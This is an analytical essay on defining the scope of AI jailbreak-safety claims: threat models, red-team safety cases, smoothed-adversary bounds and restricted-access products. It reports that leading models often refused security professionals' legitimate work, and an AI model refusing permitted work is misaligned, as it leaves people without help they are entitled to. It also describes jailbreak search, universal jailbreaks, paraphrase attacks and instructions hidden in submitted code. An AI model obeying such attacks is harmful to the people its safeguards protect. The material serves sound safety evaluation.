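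Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combines the two lines of argument to suggest that some harmful output may always remain if training preserves the range of things a model can write and the filter has limited computing power. In Dutt's experiments, more filtering lowered the rate of harmful output, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter tested. A worst-case claim with a small $\varepsilon$ allows a rate above zero, so whether the claim holds depends on how high the plateau is and whether attackers can raise it.

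VALID is a counterexample to the broadest reading of these impossibility results, because it is an external check with a proof that covers every prompt. The proof requires VALID to reject some good answers and stay on one topic. VALID also needs the main model's probabilities for its drafts, which a text-only filter doesn't have. At the extreme, a filter that blocks everything is perfectly safe. The results are therefore best read as limits on being both safe and broadly useful.

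### Finite prompts, doubtful components and hard searches

A developer could try to stay safe by accepting only prompts shorter than the length at which the theorem guarantees a bad prompt. Wolf and colleagues mention this as a possible guardrail "in theory". By their own estimates, the limit would be a few sentences at most, which would rule out much of what people use assistants for. With $\beta = 5$, training would have to reduce $\alpha$ below about $10^{-215}$ before the developer could allow 100 sentences without the formula guaranteeing a bad prompt. Even then, the developer would have no proof of safety, because the theorem doesn't rule out shorter bad prompts.

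A stronger reply is that trained models may not fit the assumptions. Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture, but Wolf and colleagues need a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable however long the text becomes. They couldn't extract such a component from a real model, so they used copies fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins. The results were encouraging for the theory, since their estimates for Llama 2 13B chat implied a shift after about three sentences and the model's behaviour did deteriorate at about that length. But the experiment tested a tendency to express disagreeable opinions, which is very different from the ability to give working instructions for a weapon, and Wolf and colleagues leave open how well the decomposition describes actual models.

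The theorem also applies only to a frozen model whose output depends solely on the text so far. A separate check like VALID's changes the output after the model has written it. If that check keeps the total probability of bad answers low for every prompt, the combined system cannot satisfy Wolf and colleagues' assumptions.

Finally, a bad prompt may exist but do little harm because finding it would take a million years of computing. Wolf and colleagues reply that their proof constructs the prompt by a practical method, and Ball and colleagues say the harmful prompts in their theorem are easy to construct. Neither result shows how much work an outsider would need to do to break a particular commercial model.

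Under a worst-case definition, a single prompt in the set that causes unsafe behaviour makes the safety claim false, even if nobody ever finds it. Making jailbreaks a thousand times harder to find therefore doesn't make the claim true if any remain in the set. To get credit for that improvement, a developer would have to state which attackers the added difficulty is meant to stop.

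## Defining the domain by the attackers it covers

Security engineers call a description of the covered attackers a threat model. It includes their goals, access, knowledge, skill and budget. A safety claim based on a threat model can be true even if some prompts would make the system fail, as long as the covered attackers are unlikely to find those prompts.

### The form of the claim

Let $A$ be a class of attackers with a stated level of access, knowledge and skill. Let $b$ be the most that each of them can spend, in hours, money or computing power, and let $g$ be their goal. The claim is

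$$\text{for every attacker in } A \text{ with budget } b,\quad \Pr[\text{the attacker achieves } g] \le \delta .$$

This claim covers every attacker in a class, rather than every input in a set as a worst-case definition does. Attackers may send anything the service accepts and choose each message based on the last answer, so the claim covers adaptive attackers without anyone having to predict what they will type.

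The assistant from the earlier example fails on just one of about a billion combinations of 30 yes/no choices, so a worst-case claim about it is false. But an attacker who gets 1,000 attempts and learns nothing from a refusal has only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the bad combination, so the threat-model claim holds for any $\delta$ above that. If each answer reveals whether the last change helped, 30 attempts are enough and the claim fails. It also fails if somebody tells the attacker the right combination. The developer therefore has to specify the attacker's access and knowledge as carefully as the attacker's budget.

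An attacker who can try all billion combinations is certain to succeed, so any pair of $b$ and $\delta$ is one point on a curve. The whole curve is more useful, because a regulator may worry about attackers with more time than the developer considered.

### Three older versions

Cryptographers have made claims of this form since the 1980s. They define a game between an attacker and the encryption scheme. In one such game, the attacker can have messages of their choice encrypted, and must then tell which of two new messages a ciphertext contains. Cryptographers claim that any program running for at most $t$ steps wins with a probability at most slightly above one half. This limits the attacker's computing power and access but not their strategy. Cryptographers also normally assume that the attacker knows the whole design except the key. If guessing is the only way to find a 128-bit key, an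 attacker who tests a trillion keys a second for a year has about one chance in $10^{19}$ of finding it.

Security claims in cryptography usually depend on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Cryptographers have studied those problems for decades. Developers of language models have no comparable problem to support a claim about jailbreaks, so they have to rely on tests and expert judgement.

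The Common Criteria (2022) is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. The developer states how strong an attacker the product should resist, usually rated Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. *The public domain* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists the five factors behind the rating: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. Evaluators look for flaws and judge whether an attacker of the stated strength could exploit them.

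A product can pass an evaluation with known flaws. FMV's *scheme note 22 vulnerability assessment*, a guide from a Swedish certification body, describes a grade of evaluation that covers only Basic attackers. Evaluators report any remaining flaws that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit, but they don't consider attacks that would require a Moderate or stronger attacker.

The evaluators' own search also depends on the grade. At the two lowest of the five levels of vulnerability analysis, they need to know the flaws discussed on mailing lists and in security bulletins. From the third level up, they also search conference papers and university theses.

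Ratings like these go out of date as tools improve. The textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* gives the example of bank vaults certified to resist attack for ten minutes, which burglars can now open much faster with a modern angle grinder or a burning bar.

In nuclear security, a design basis threat describes the insiders and outsiders who might try to steal material or sabotage a plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains how to write one in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). Its template has blanks for the number of attackers, their funding, weapons, tools and computer skills, their willingness to kill or die, and whether an insider helps them, but not for how often they will attack.

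Officials start from a national threat assessment and screen out adversaries who lack the capability or the motive. They should keep a group on the list even if existing defences would stop it, because the operator might later remove those defences if no listed attacker made them necessary. The result has to be an adversary who could really exist, so they should not simply combine the most extreme traits of every group. They then adjust the description for policy reasons. Uncertain intelligence is a reason to assume stronger attackers, while the cost of protection can be a reason to assume weaker ones.

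A nuclear power station can therefore have both kinds of domain definition. Engineers test its protection software against a probability distribution over plant incidents, and design its fences and guard posts against a list of attackers.

### From an attacker model to test data

A threat model can also help testers choose their inputs. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in 2014, describe an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, work out how such an attacker would change the data, and test the classifier on the result. For inputs $x$ of a given class $y$, such as spam, the test distribution is

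$$p(x \mid y) = \pi\, p(x \mid y, \text{attacked}) + (1-\pi)\, p(x \mid y, \text{not attacked}),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of that class that attackers have manipulated. This has the same form as the mixture of ordinary and hostile traffic in the attempt to count attackers as part of the input distribution. The difference is that the hostile part comes from a model of the attacker instead of last year's logs.

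Suppose a spammer knows which words a filter looks for and can change up to five words in a message without spoiling the advertisement. The tester takes each spam message in the test set, makes the five changes that lower its spam score the most, and measures how many messages the filter still catches. The tester then repeats this for one word, two words and so on, and plots the detection rate against the number of words the attacker can change. When the developer retrains the filter, the tester works out the best changes again so that the test data target the new filter's weaknesses.

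A test result covers only the kind of change that the tester modelled, so it does not cover a spammer who puts the whole message into a picture. For a simple filter, a program can at least find the attacker's best five changes. But nobody can compute the best jailbreak that a person could write in 40 hours, so developers of language models hire people to look for one.

### A safety case for an AI assistant

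In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how to use such a search to estimate risk. Their hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer wants to show that the expected harm the assistant adds, measured for instance in deaths per year, is below some threshold.

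The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on inputs and outputs, checks users' identities, bans repeat offenders, and patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. The evaluation then goes as follows:

1. Threat-model experts write a set of harmful requests, representative of the help a novice would need.
2. A red team, made up of people paid to break the safeguards, tries to get those requests answered. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the answer of a model without safeguards).
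3. The developer plots the number of requests each member has fulfilled against the time spent.
4. The developer adds the time that account bans would have cost. A separate team estimates this by trying to get round the identity checks.
5. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them. This gives $E(r)$, the time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards.
6. An "uplift model" converts that time into expected harm.

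The red team should be better at breaking safeguards than the novices it stands in for, so that $E(r)$ is more likely to be too low than too high. The developer hires people who have a record of breaking safeguards and own no shares in the company, and pays them well for success. Red team members can attempt the requests in any order, which a real novice could not, and can buy jailbreaks on black markets.

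During the evaluation, the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests as well as daily. Otherwise, a red-team member who finds a new jailbreak could run through the whole list of requests before the next daily patch, whereas a novice is unlikely to benefit from more than about three answers a day.

The uplift model needs six other inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Number of attempts | Experts |
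| $D$ | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts |
| $f_T(t)$ | Distribution of the time novices will spend on an attempt | Experts |
| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Chance of success after time $t$ with no assistant available | Experts |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | Chance of success after time $t$ with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
| $Q$ | Requests a novice makes per day to an assistant without safeguards | Experts, using the same tests |
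| $E(r)$ | Time needed to get $r$ requests past the safeguards | Red team |

The expected harm in any scenario is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt,$$

with the success curve $p$ for that scenario. The curve for the assistant with safeguards comes from

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In words, the safeguards don't change what a novice can achieve with $r$ answers, only how long it takes to get them. The uplift is $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$, the harm with the protected assistant minus the harm with no assistant. (The paper's formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ prints the curve for the assistant without safeguards, evidently by mistake.)

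Suppose that novices make 100 attempts a year, and that each needs 90 answers for a 10% chance of success. At three answers a day, this takes 30 days without safeguards. If 40 of the 100 novices are willing to spend that long, about four succeed. Suppose also that the red team needs 60 days to get 90 requests past the safeguards, which raises the time needed for the same 10% chance to 90 days. If only five novices would persist, the expected number of successes falls to 0.5. If 0.2 would have succeeded with no assistant at all, the uplift is 0.3 successes a year with safeguards, compared with 3.8 without them. Multiplying the uplift by the damage each success does gives the expected added damage per year.

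The calculation requires the developer to explain what the red team's hours imply about risk, whereas reporting only that "testers needed 60 days" does not. But only $E(r)$ comes from attacking the system, and the final figure depends just as much on how many novices will try and how soon they will give up. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is generally better than no model, but warn that developers who respond to the uncertainty with very cautious assumptions may end up "crying wolf".

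The result is also an average over attackers, so it again depends on a distribution. A distribution over attackers is easier to defend than one over prompts, because the number of people who want to cause mass harm probably depends less on the wording of recent jailbreaks than prompts do. The model assumes that this number is fixed, but some people may try only because they have heard that the safeguards are weak.

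### How developers and governments name attackers

The safety case follows a five-step procedure from *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. The institute recommends that outside parties gather or assess some of the evidence.

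The AI Security Institute gives the example of a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from being able to carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model. Taken literally, this covers every user, whatever their budget, so one success by a foreign intelligence service would violate it. The institute calls it "valuable" to add which threat actors the developer is considering and on what assumptions. That addition seems essential for any claim about a general-purpose model, because without it the requirement is a worst-case claim that the developer is unlikely to meet.

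After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks that outline how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed all twelve against 65 criteria, note that legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way to hold the companies accountable. How a framework describes attackers may therefore come to have legal consequences.

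The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks describe attackers mainly by background. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerned help to novices with a basic relevant technical background, and its higher one concerned help to experts. Anthropic's lower threshold concerned help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and its higher one concerned help to state programmes with moderate resources. These categories determine how dangerous a model must be before stronger safeguards apply. They set neither a budget nor a limit on how often such an attacker may succeed once the safeguards are in place, so they supply the $A$ and $g$ of a threat-model claim but not the $b$ and $\delta$.

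### From one attacker to a thousand

A limit on each attacker's chance of success can look reassuring and still allow many successes. Suppose that the time it takes an attacker to find a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 hours. An attacker who gives up after 10 hours succeeds with probability

$$1 - e^{-10/100} \approx 9.5\% .$$

If 1,000 such attackers try, about 95 will succeed. If they all start at once and work independently, the first success comes after six minutes on average. That person can post the jailbreak, and others can then use it without spending 100 hours finding their own.

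The group spends 10,000 hours in total, and under an exponential distribution it makes no difference whether one person or a thousand people do the work. To keep the chance of even one success below 5%, the mean time to success would have to be about 195,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work. Real attackers differ in skill, which makes the average even less informative, because the first success usually comes from one of the best.

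If each of $N$ attackers succeeds with probability at most $\delta$, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most $N\delta$. This bound holds even if they all try the same tricks, but the developer must know $N$ to calculate it. The bound no longer applies if the attackers share what they learn, because each then has knowledge that the threat model did not allow for. In that case, the developer can treat the group as one attacker with a combined budget.

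The defenders could try to find the jailbreaks first. *Assurance and Sustainability* illustrates why this is hard. A product contains a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours a year finds about ten of them. A defender with 100 million hours finds about 100,000, but has only about a 10% chance of finding any particular one of the attacker's ten and a negligible chance of finding them all.

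The chapter acknowledges that real bugs are related, so one fix can remove many at once. Jailbreaks are often related too, so a developer who trains a classifier to recognise requests written in code may block thousands of prompts that nobody has tried yet.

Clymer and colleagues do not rely on preventing a shared jailbreak. They simulate a year in which novices start attempts at random times, and assume that at some point a universal jailbreak appears that works on any request and that anyone can use. From then on, every novice progresses as fast as if the assistant had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of foreseeing such a rise, so it would act well before then.

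This replaces a very small $\delta$ with a fast response, which is a much more realistic requirement for a developer. It works only if harm takes a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues say a one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed large-scale harm within days, and they leave such cases as an open problem. They also assume the jailbreak does not attract new attackers. If publicity doubled the number of attempts, the three months would shrink.

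The response time depends on when the developer learns of the jailbreak. After release, the red team keeps working and watches social media and black markets, and the developer pays for reported jailbreaks. The developer will probably hear about a jailbreak that spreads widely, while one that a single person keeps private helps only that person. The hardest case is a closed group that is large enough to make many attempts and keeps its method secret.

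### Harm to others, unlisted attackers and accidents

Khlaaf objects that threat modelling addresses security rather than safety. Security engineers protect a system from hostile surroundings, especially by protecting its data and keeping it running, while safety engineers keep the system from harming its surroundings. On this view, a threat model can show that nobody is likely to steal a model's weights or shut down the service, but it can't measure the harm the model does to people. Khlaaf adds that the usual methods of scoring threats give subjective results.

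Whether the objection applies depends on the goal $g$ in the claim. If $g$ is reading a chatbot's hidden instructions, we can infer little about harm from a bound on $g$, but if $g$ is getting usable instructions for a weapon, the people at risk are outside the system. A jailbreaker defeats a protection (a security failure) to make the model dangerous to others (a safety failure). Khlaaf partly allows for this, since a threat can count as one type of hazard within a wider safety assessment.

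The safety case of Clymer and colleagues is close to that arrangement. The red team's hours measure security, and converting them into an estimate of harm requires $a$, $D$ and the success curves, which describe the world outside the model. The estimate is still open to the charge of subjectivity, because those inputs come largely from expert surveys.

Khlaaf also argues that what AI developers call red teaming is usually just stress testing. Developers probe a model for bad answers and then update it, whereas red teams in cybersecurity test whether an organisation can detect and respond to an attack. Clymer and colleagues' evaluation is closer to the cybersecurity version because the red team has to contend with monitoring, bans and patches while it works.

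A threat model also excludes some attackers, so a claim about novices with less than $30,000 gives no assurance about a trained virologist or an intelligence service. The developer in the example uses expert assessments of the assistant's capabilities to argue that it can push risk above the threshold only by helping novices. That argument may be reasonable for a model with less expertise than a virologist, but it weakens as models become more capable.

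The only safety claim that covers every attacker without listing them is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an "inability safety case". Once a model has the capability, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep threat actors from using it, and must again specify which threat actors.

Nuclear regulators accept that operators cannot defend against every attacker. According to the IAEA, the state sets a capability threshold and takes primary responsibility for defence against attackers above it. Officials record why they excluded each adversary from the threat description and reconsider if new information changes those reasons. They might review the whole description every 12 to 18 months, or sooner after an attack anywhere in the world.

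AI developers could easily copy the record-keeping, though 18 months is a long time between reviews in their field. The division of responsibility is harder to copy, because a government can send soldiers to a reactor but can't easily keep a foreign intelligence service off a chat service that anyone can use.

Whoever writes the list also has an incentive to keep it short. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes how this affected the Common Criteria, where vendors pay for the evaluations and choose the laboratory. Some vendors wrote security requirements that covered only what they could easily do, for example including a device's start-up code but leaving out most of its operating system. Requirements for smartcards emphasised keeping the chip design secret, although most real attacks didn't require knowing the design. Britain withdrew from the scheme in 2019. A developer can always make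 a threat-model claim true by picking a weak enough attacker, so someone else should at least review the choice.

The claim does not cover accidents. A person who asks in good faith about a medicine and gets the wrong dose is not in $A$ or trying to achieve $g$. An assistant could resist every novice in the threat model and still mislead thousands of ordinary users. Tests drawn at random from ordinary traffic measure that kind of failure well, so the developer can report the result as a second claim.

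## Limiting what users can do until statistics apply again

A developer can also keep the domain definition and restrict what users can do. If attackers can no longer concentrate on the inputs that make the system fail, random tests become informative about attacks too. The theory of smooth adversaries gives the exact relation between how rare the failures are and how tight the restrictions have to be.

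### A cap on concentration

The theory grew out of a puzzle about algorithms. The simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, takes exponential time on specially constructed inputs, yet runs quickly on the ones that come up in practice. Spielman and Teng tackled such cases in 2004 by supposing that an adversary picks the worst input and random noise then shifts it slightly. In later versions the adversary picks a whole distribution, within limits on how concentrated it may be, and the input is a random draw from it. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, call a distribution $\mu$ σ-smooth if every set of inputs $A$ satisfies

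$$\mu(A) \le \frac{P(A)}{\sigma},$$

where $P$ is a reference distribution and $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\sigma = 1$ the adversary has to use $P$ itself. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, the adversary becomes free to send any input at will. That paper takes $P$ to be uniform, but Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, note that their results also hold for any other known reference distribution. An operational profile could serve as one.

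Now let $A$ be the set of inputs on which a system fails. If the failure probability is $10^{-6}$ under $P$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, an attacker can raise it to at most

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{0.01} = 10^{-4}$$

per query. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly where every failure is.

Like the scale factor in Bishop and Povyakalo's bound, the factor $1/\sigma$ limits how many times likelier an input may be in use than in the tests. With $\sigma = 0.01$, attackers could raise a class that makes up 0.2% of the tests to 20% of demands, but not to 100%. The smoothness condition is stronger in one way, because it limits every set of inputs, including a single phrasing that nobody has thought of, whereas the scale factor covers only the classes that testers have listed. This protection requires more tests. Showing a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ under attack, at 99% confidence, means showing $10^{-6}$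 under $P$, which takes about 4.6 million failure-free tests instead of 46,000.

### Attackers who learn from earlier answers

The cap applies to each query whatever came before it, so it also covers adaptive attackers. Over $T$ queries, the expected number of failures is at most $T$ times the bound for one query. In the example, the expected number of failures over 1,000 queries is at most 0.1.

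That calculation applies to a system that stays the same. Haghtalab and colleagues mainly study systems that keep learning while the adversary watches. For example, a filter might score requests for risk between 0 and 1 and have to learn the cut-off above which they are harmful. It guesses whether each request is harmful, then finds out the right answer. A worst-case adversary can always choose a score in the interval where the cut-off might still lie and make the filter's guess wrong. Each mistake can halve that interval, but the adversary can keep causing mistakes forever by using scores with more decimal places.

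Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) point out in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* that a smooth adversary eventually cannot place scores precisely enough to land reliably in the shrinking interval. After 20 halvings, the interval is about a millionth wide. If the reference distribution is uniform and $\sigma = 0.01$, the next score falls inside it with probability at most $10^{-4}$.

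The general result, from the 2021 paper, is that a class of rules can be learned against adaptive smooth adversaries exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every combination of yes and no answers. For cut-offs it is one, because no cut-off can flag the lower of two scores and pass the higher. A class can be learned if the learner's regret, meaning its mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule in the class, becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds. The same condition applies to learning from ordinary random samples. Learning against an unrestricted adversary requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even cut-offs fail because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

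The proof works by hiding the attacker's inputs in a crowd of random ones, a technique known as coupling. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and the attacker draws uniformly from a set of $\sigma n$ of them, which the attacker may choose after seeing everything so far. (Every smooth distribution is a mixture of uniform draws from sets at least this large.) Take $k$ random draws from all $n$ inputs. The chance that none of them falls in the attacker's set is $(1-\sigma)^k$. If some do, pick one of those at random. It has exactly the distribution of the attacker's own draw, so it can stand in for it. Over $T$ rounds, the attacker's inputs are all among $kT$ independent random draws with probability at least

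$$1 - T(1-\sigma)^k .$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, $k = 2{,}000$ and 1,000 rounds, the attacker's 1,000 inputs are all among two million random ones, except with a probability of about two in a million. So if two million random inputs seldom cluster in a small problem region, the attacker's inputs seldom will either.

For a VC dimension of $d$, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most roughly $\sqrt{Td\,\ln(T/d\sigma)}$, so $\sigma$ affects the bound only through a logarithm. With a million rounds and $d = 10$, and ignoring constants, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ raises the bound from about 12,700 to 15,900 extra mistakes. For a system that doesn't learn, the same change would multiply the failure bound by 10,000.

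Still, this guarantee is about averages. It allows thousands of mistakes along the way and assumes that the learner finds out the right answer each time, so it suits a spam filter much better than a model that might give out weapon-making instructions. A neural network's VC dimension also grows with its number of weights, so for a large model the bound would be too loose to be useful until after an enormous number of rounds.

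*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) leaves the adversary unrestricted and relaxes the benchmark it compares the learner against. One such benchmark is the best rule that stays correct when each input moves a small distance. This requires a meaningful measure of distance between inputs, which researchers roughly have for images but don't have for prompts.

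### Users who pay to change their inputs

Costs can also limit attackers. Hardt and colleagues introduced a model of this in 2016 under the name strategic classification. In the version that *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) sets out, users know the classifier $f$, and a user with features $x$ presents whatever $x'$ maximises

$$f(x') - c(x, x'),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. Nobody pays more for a change than a favourable answer is worth, so the cost limits how far anyone will move.

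The developer can allow for that movement in advance. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), people with a score of 50 or more are qualified, but the decision-maker sets the passing score at 52. Suppose people are willing to raise their scores by at most two points to pass. People at 50 and 51 then move up to 52, while somebody at 49 would need three points and gives up. For classifiers that add up weighted features, *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that, under its cost model, the best response to such behaviour is to shift the threshold of the ordinary optimal classifier.

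The model fits loan applications better than jailbreaks. It assumes that everyone knows the cost function, which for a jailbreaker is mainly the effort of finding a wording that works. Once somebody posts one, others can paste it with no effort. Paid accounts and bans add some deterrent, but they may not stop an attacker who badly wants the answer.

Costs also don't prevent concentration, because they limit how far each user can move but, unlike a smoothness cap, let them all move to the same place. In the example, every user who moves ends up at exactly 52, so if the system has a flaw there, they will all reach it.

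### Free text and precise control

If a user can send an exact input $x$ whenever they like, $\mu$ gives that input a probability of 1. The smoothness condition then requires $\sigma$ to be no larger than $P(x)$, that input's probability in ordinary use. The table shows what follows for a system that fails on one in a million inputs drawn from $P$.

| What the user can fix exactly | Smallest possible $1/\sigma$ | Failure bound per query |
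|---|---|---|
| One typed character | 95 | about $10^{-4}$ |
| One item from a menu of 200 | 200 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Three typed characters | 857,375 | 0.86 |
| A prompt of 100 tokens | $10^{100}$ | none |

The first three rows assume that ordinary users choose every option equally often and that an English keyboard has 95 printable characters. The last row assumes that each token of an ordinary prompt has a probability of about one in ten given the text before it.

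So $\sigma = 0.01$ allows only about as much control as choosing a single character, though it sounds lenient. If the system fails one random test in a million, letting users choose three characters raises the bound on the failure rate to nearly 1. The main objection to the approach is that an ordinary text box lets users type thousands of characters, which puts the bound far above 1, where it guarantees nothing. The system may still hold up against attackers, but random tests no longer show that it will.

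Measuring $\sigma$ over coarser features, such as topic and language, may give a usable number. But a jailbreak may depend on a feature that nobody listed, and the same weakness applies to grouping tests into classes.

### Ways to take that control away

A fixed menu removes users' precise control over inputs. With 200 permitted requests, testers can run each one thousands of times, so the developer hardly needs the theory. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues study a similar formal setting, in which the adversary must choose its inputs from a list the learner knows in advance. The best achievable regret then grows very slowly with the length of the list.

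Menus no longer provide this protection in a conversation. Ten successive choices from 200 items produce about $10^{23}$ possible histories, and a model that reads the whole history may fail on one of them. To keep the protection, the service would have to process each request without the earlier ones.

A template is a menu with blanks to fill in. If a pharmacy's template offers 1,000 medicines and 50 doses, there are 50,000 combinations, which is few enough to test them all. Adding a comment box brings back the problem of free text.

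Rate limits reduce $T$ but don't change $\sigma$. If the failure probability per query is at most $10^{-4}$, a user with 100 queries a day could cause up to 3.65 expected failures a year, and cutting the allowance to ten a day would reduce that to 0.365. But these figures hold only if there is already a cap on concentration. Without one, rate limits slow down an attacker who is still searching for a jailbreak, but don't stop one who already has a working jailbreak and needs only one query.

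The service could also rewrite each prompt at random before the model sees it. This resembles the original form of smoothed analysis, in which noise shifts the adversary's choice. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty treat that form as equivalent to a cap on concentration. But a useful rewriter of text has to preserve the meaning. If one ordinary prompt in ten million is about a certain toxin, an attacker who asks about the toxin always gets a rewritten prompt about it. That is ten million times the ordinary rate, so $\sigma$ is at most $10^{-7}$ however well the rewriter scrambles the wording.

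Rewriting can even help an attacker. Angell and colleagues tried 25 paraphrases of one request, and the most effective had a 28% chance of drawing a harmful answer, although the original almost never did. If a rewriter picked one of those 25 at random, an attacker who sent the original would succeed at least 1.1% of the time. The rewriter would hinder only attackers who already had one of the more effective wordings.

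Building a product for one narrow task is more practical. Khlaaf's separate assessment of each application narrows the system's purpose, and domain certification narrows its answers, but neither restricts what users can type. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that do. The company considers the risk highest when users have direct access to a model and can try to steer it. In a product for fixing security flaws, the model runs in the background on a set task, and the customer receives suggested patches but cannot prompt it. Anthropic calls the remaining risk "much lower" but gives no figure.

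Such a product doesn't achieve a large $\sigma$, because the customer still supplies the code, and code can contain any text, including instructions to the model. Most of the protection probably comes from limiting the task and the output, and even that protection is incomplete, since a patch reveals where the flaw was.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) ranks outside developers' products by how much control customers get. Developers can apply to offer a managed service, in which their own staff operate the model and review what customers receive. They can also apply to offer a "constrained product", whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model are "not yet available".

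### Wider access for verified users

Restrictions are easier to accept if people with a good reason can be exempted. AI developers have tried such exemptions mainly in computer security, where defenders and attackers need similar skills. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a general release of its strongest model would require safeguards against misuse that, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built.

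The first programmes differed greatly in size. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after verification. OpenAI's stated principle was that access should scale with "trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

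Both companies now have formal access tiers. Anthropic's lowest tier, for defensive work such as analysing malware, is open to individuals who prove their identity. The next tier covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 approved users each. The highest tier is for testing critical systems such as power grids. It has a limit of 25 users and involves a review with the US government.

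OpenAI also ties access to how capable the model is. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards on the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra. Reducing refusals on Astra requires Daybreak Red, which is closed to individual applicants. Organisations may not use either tier to serve their own customers.

Compliance can differ greatly between tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only under Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%.

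Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). This is good evidence that the access helped defenders. Neither this number nor OpenAI's completion rates measure how many attackers the checks keep out.

Verification doesn't raise $\sigma$, because a verified user can type as freely as anyone else. It can, however, reduce the hostile share of traffic and limit the number of attackers, since a banned person can't easily return under another name. Definitions based on a mixture of ordinary and hostile traffic, or on a threat model, need those quantities, so verification supports these definitions more than it restores random sampling.

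### What the restrictions cost

The biggest drawback is that interfaces that make $\sigma$ large enough to be useful exclude most of what people use a general-purpose assistant for. A menu may be fine for checking a bank balance or renewing a prescription, but someone who wants help with a difficult letter has to be able to describe it in their own words.

Softer restrictions also get in the way of legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block some permitted work. It aims to answer applications for the lowest tier in two days and for the middle tier in two weeks, though in autumn 2026 high demand was delaying answers for the middle tier.

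*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this kind of cost as "social burden", the average that qualified people must bear to get the right decision. In the jury example, it falls on the people at 50 and 51, who were qualified all along. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) adds that the same change may burden one group more than another.

Access programmes are uneven in the same way. For Anthropic's middle tier, an established testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an accreditation. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Independent researchers can't apply, however skilled they are. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result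 as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

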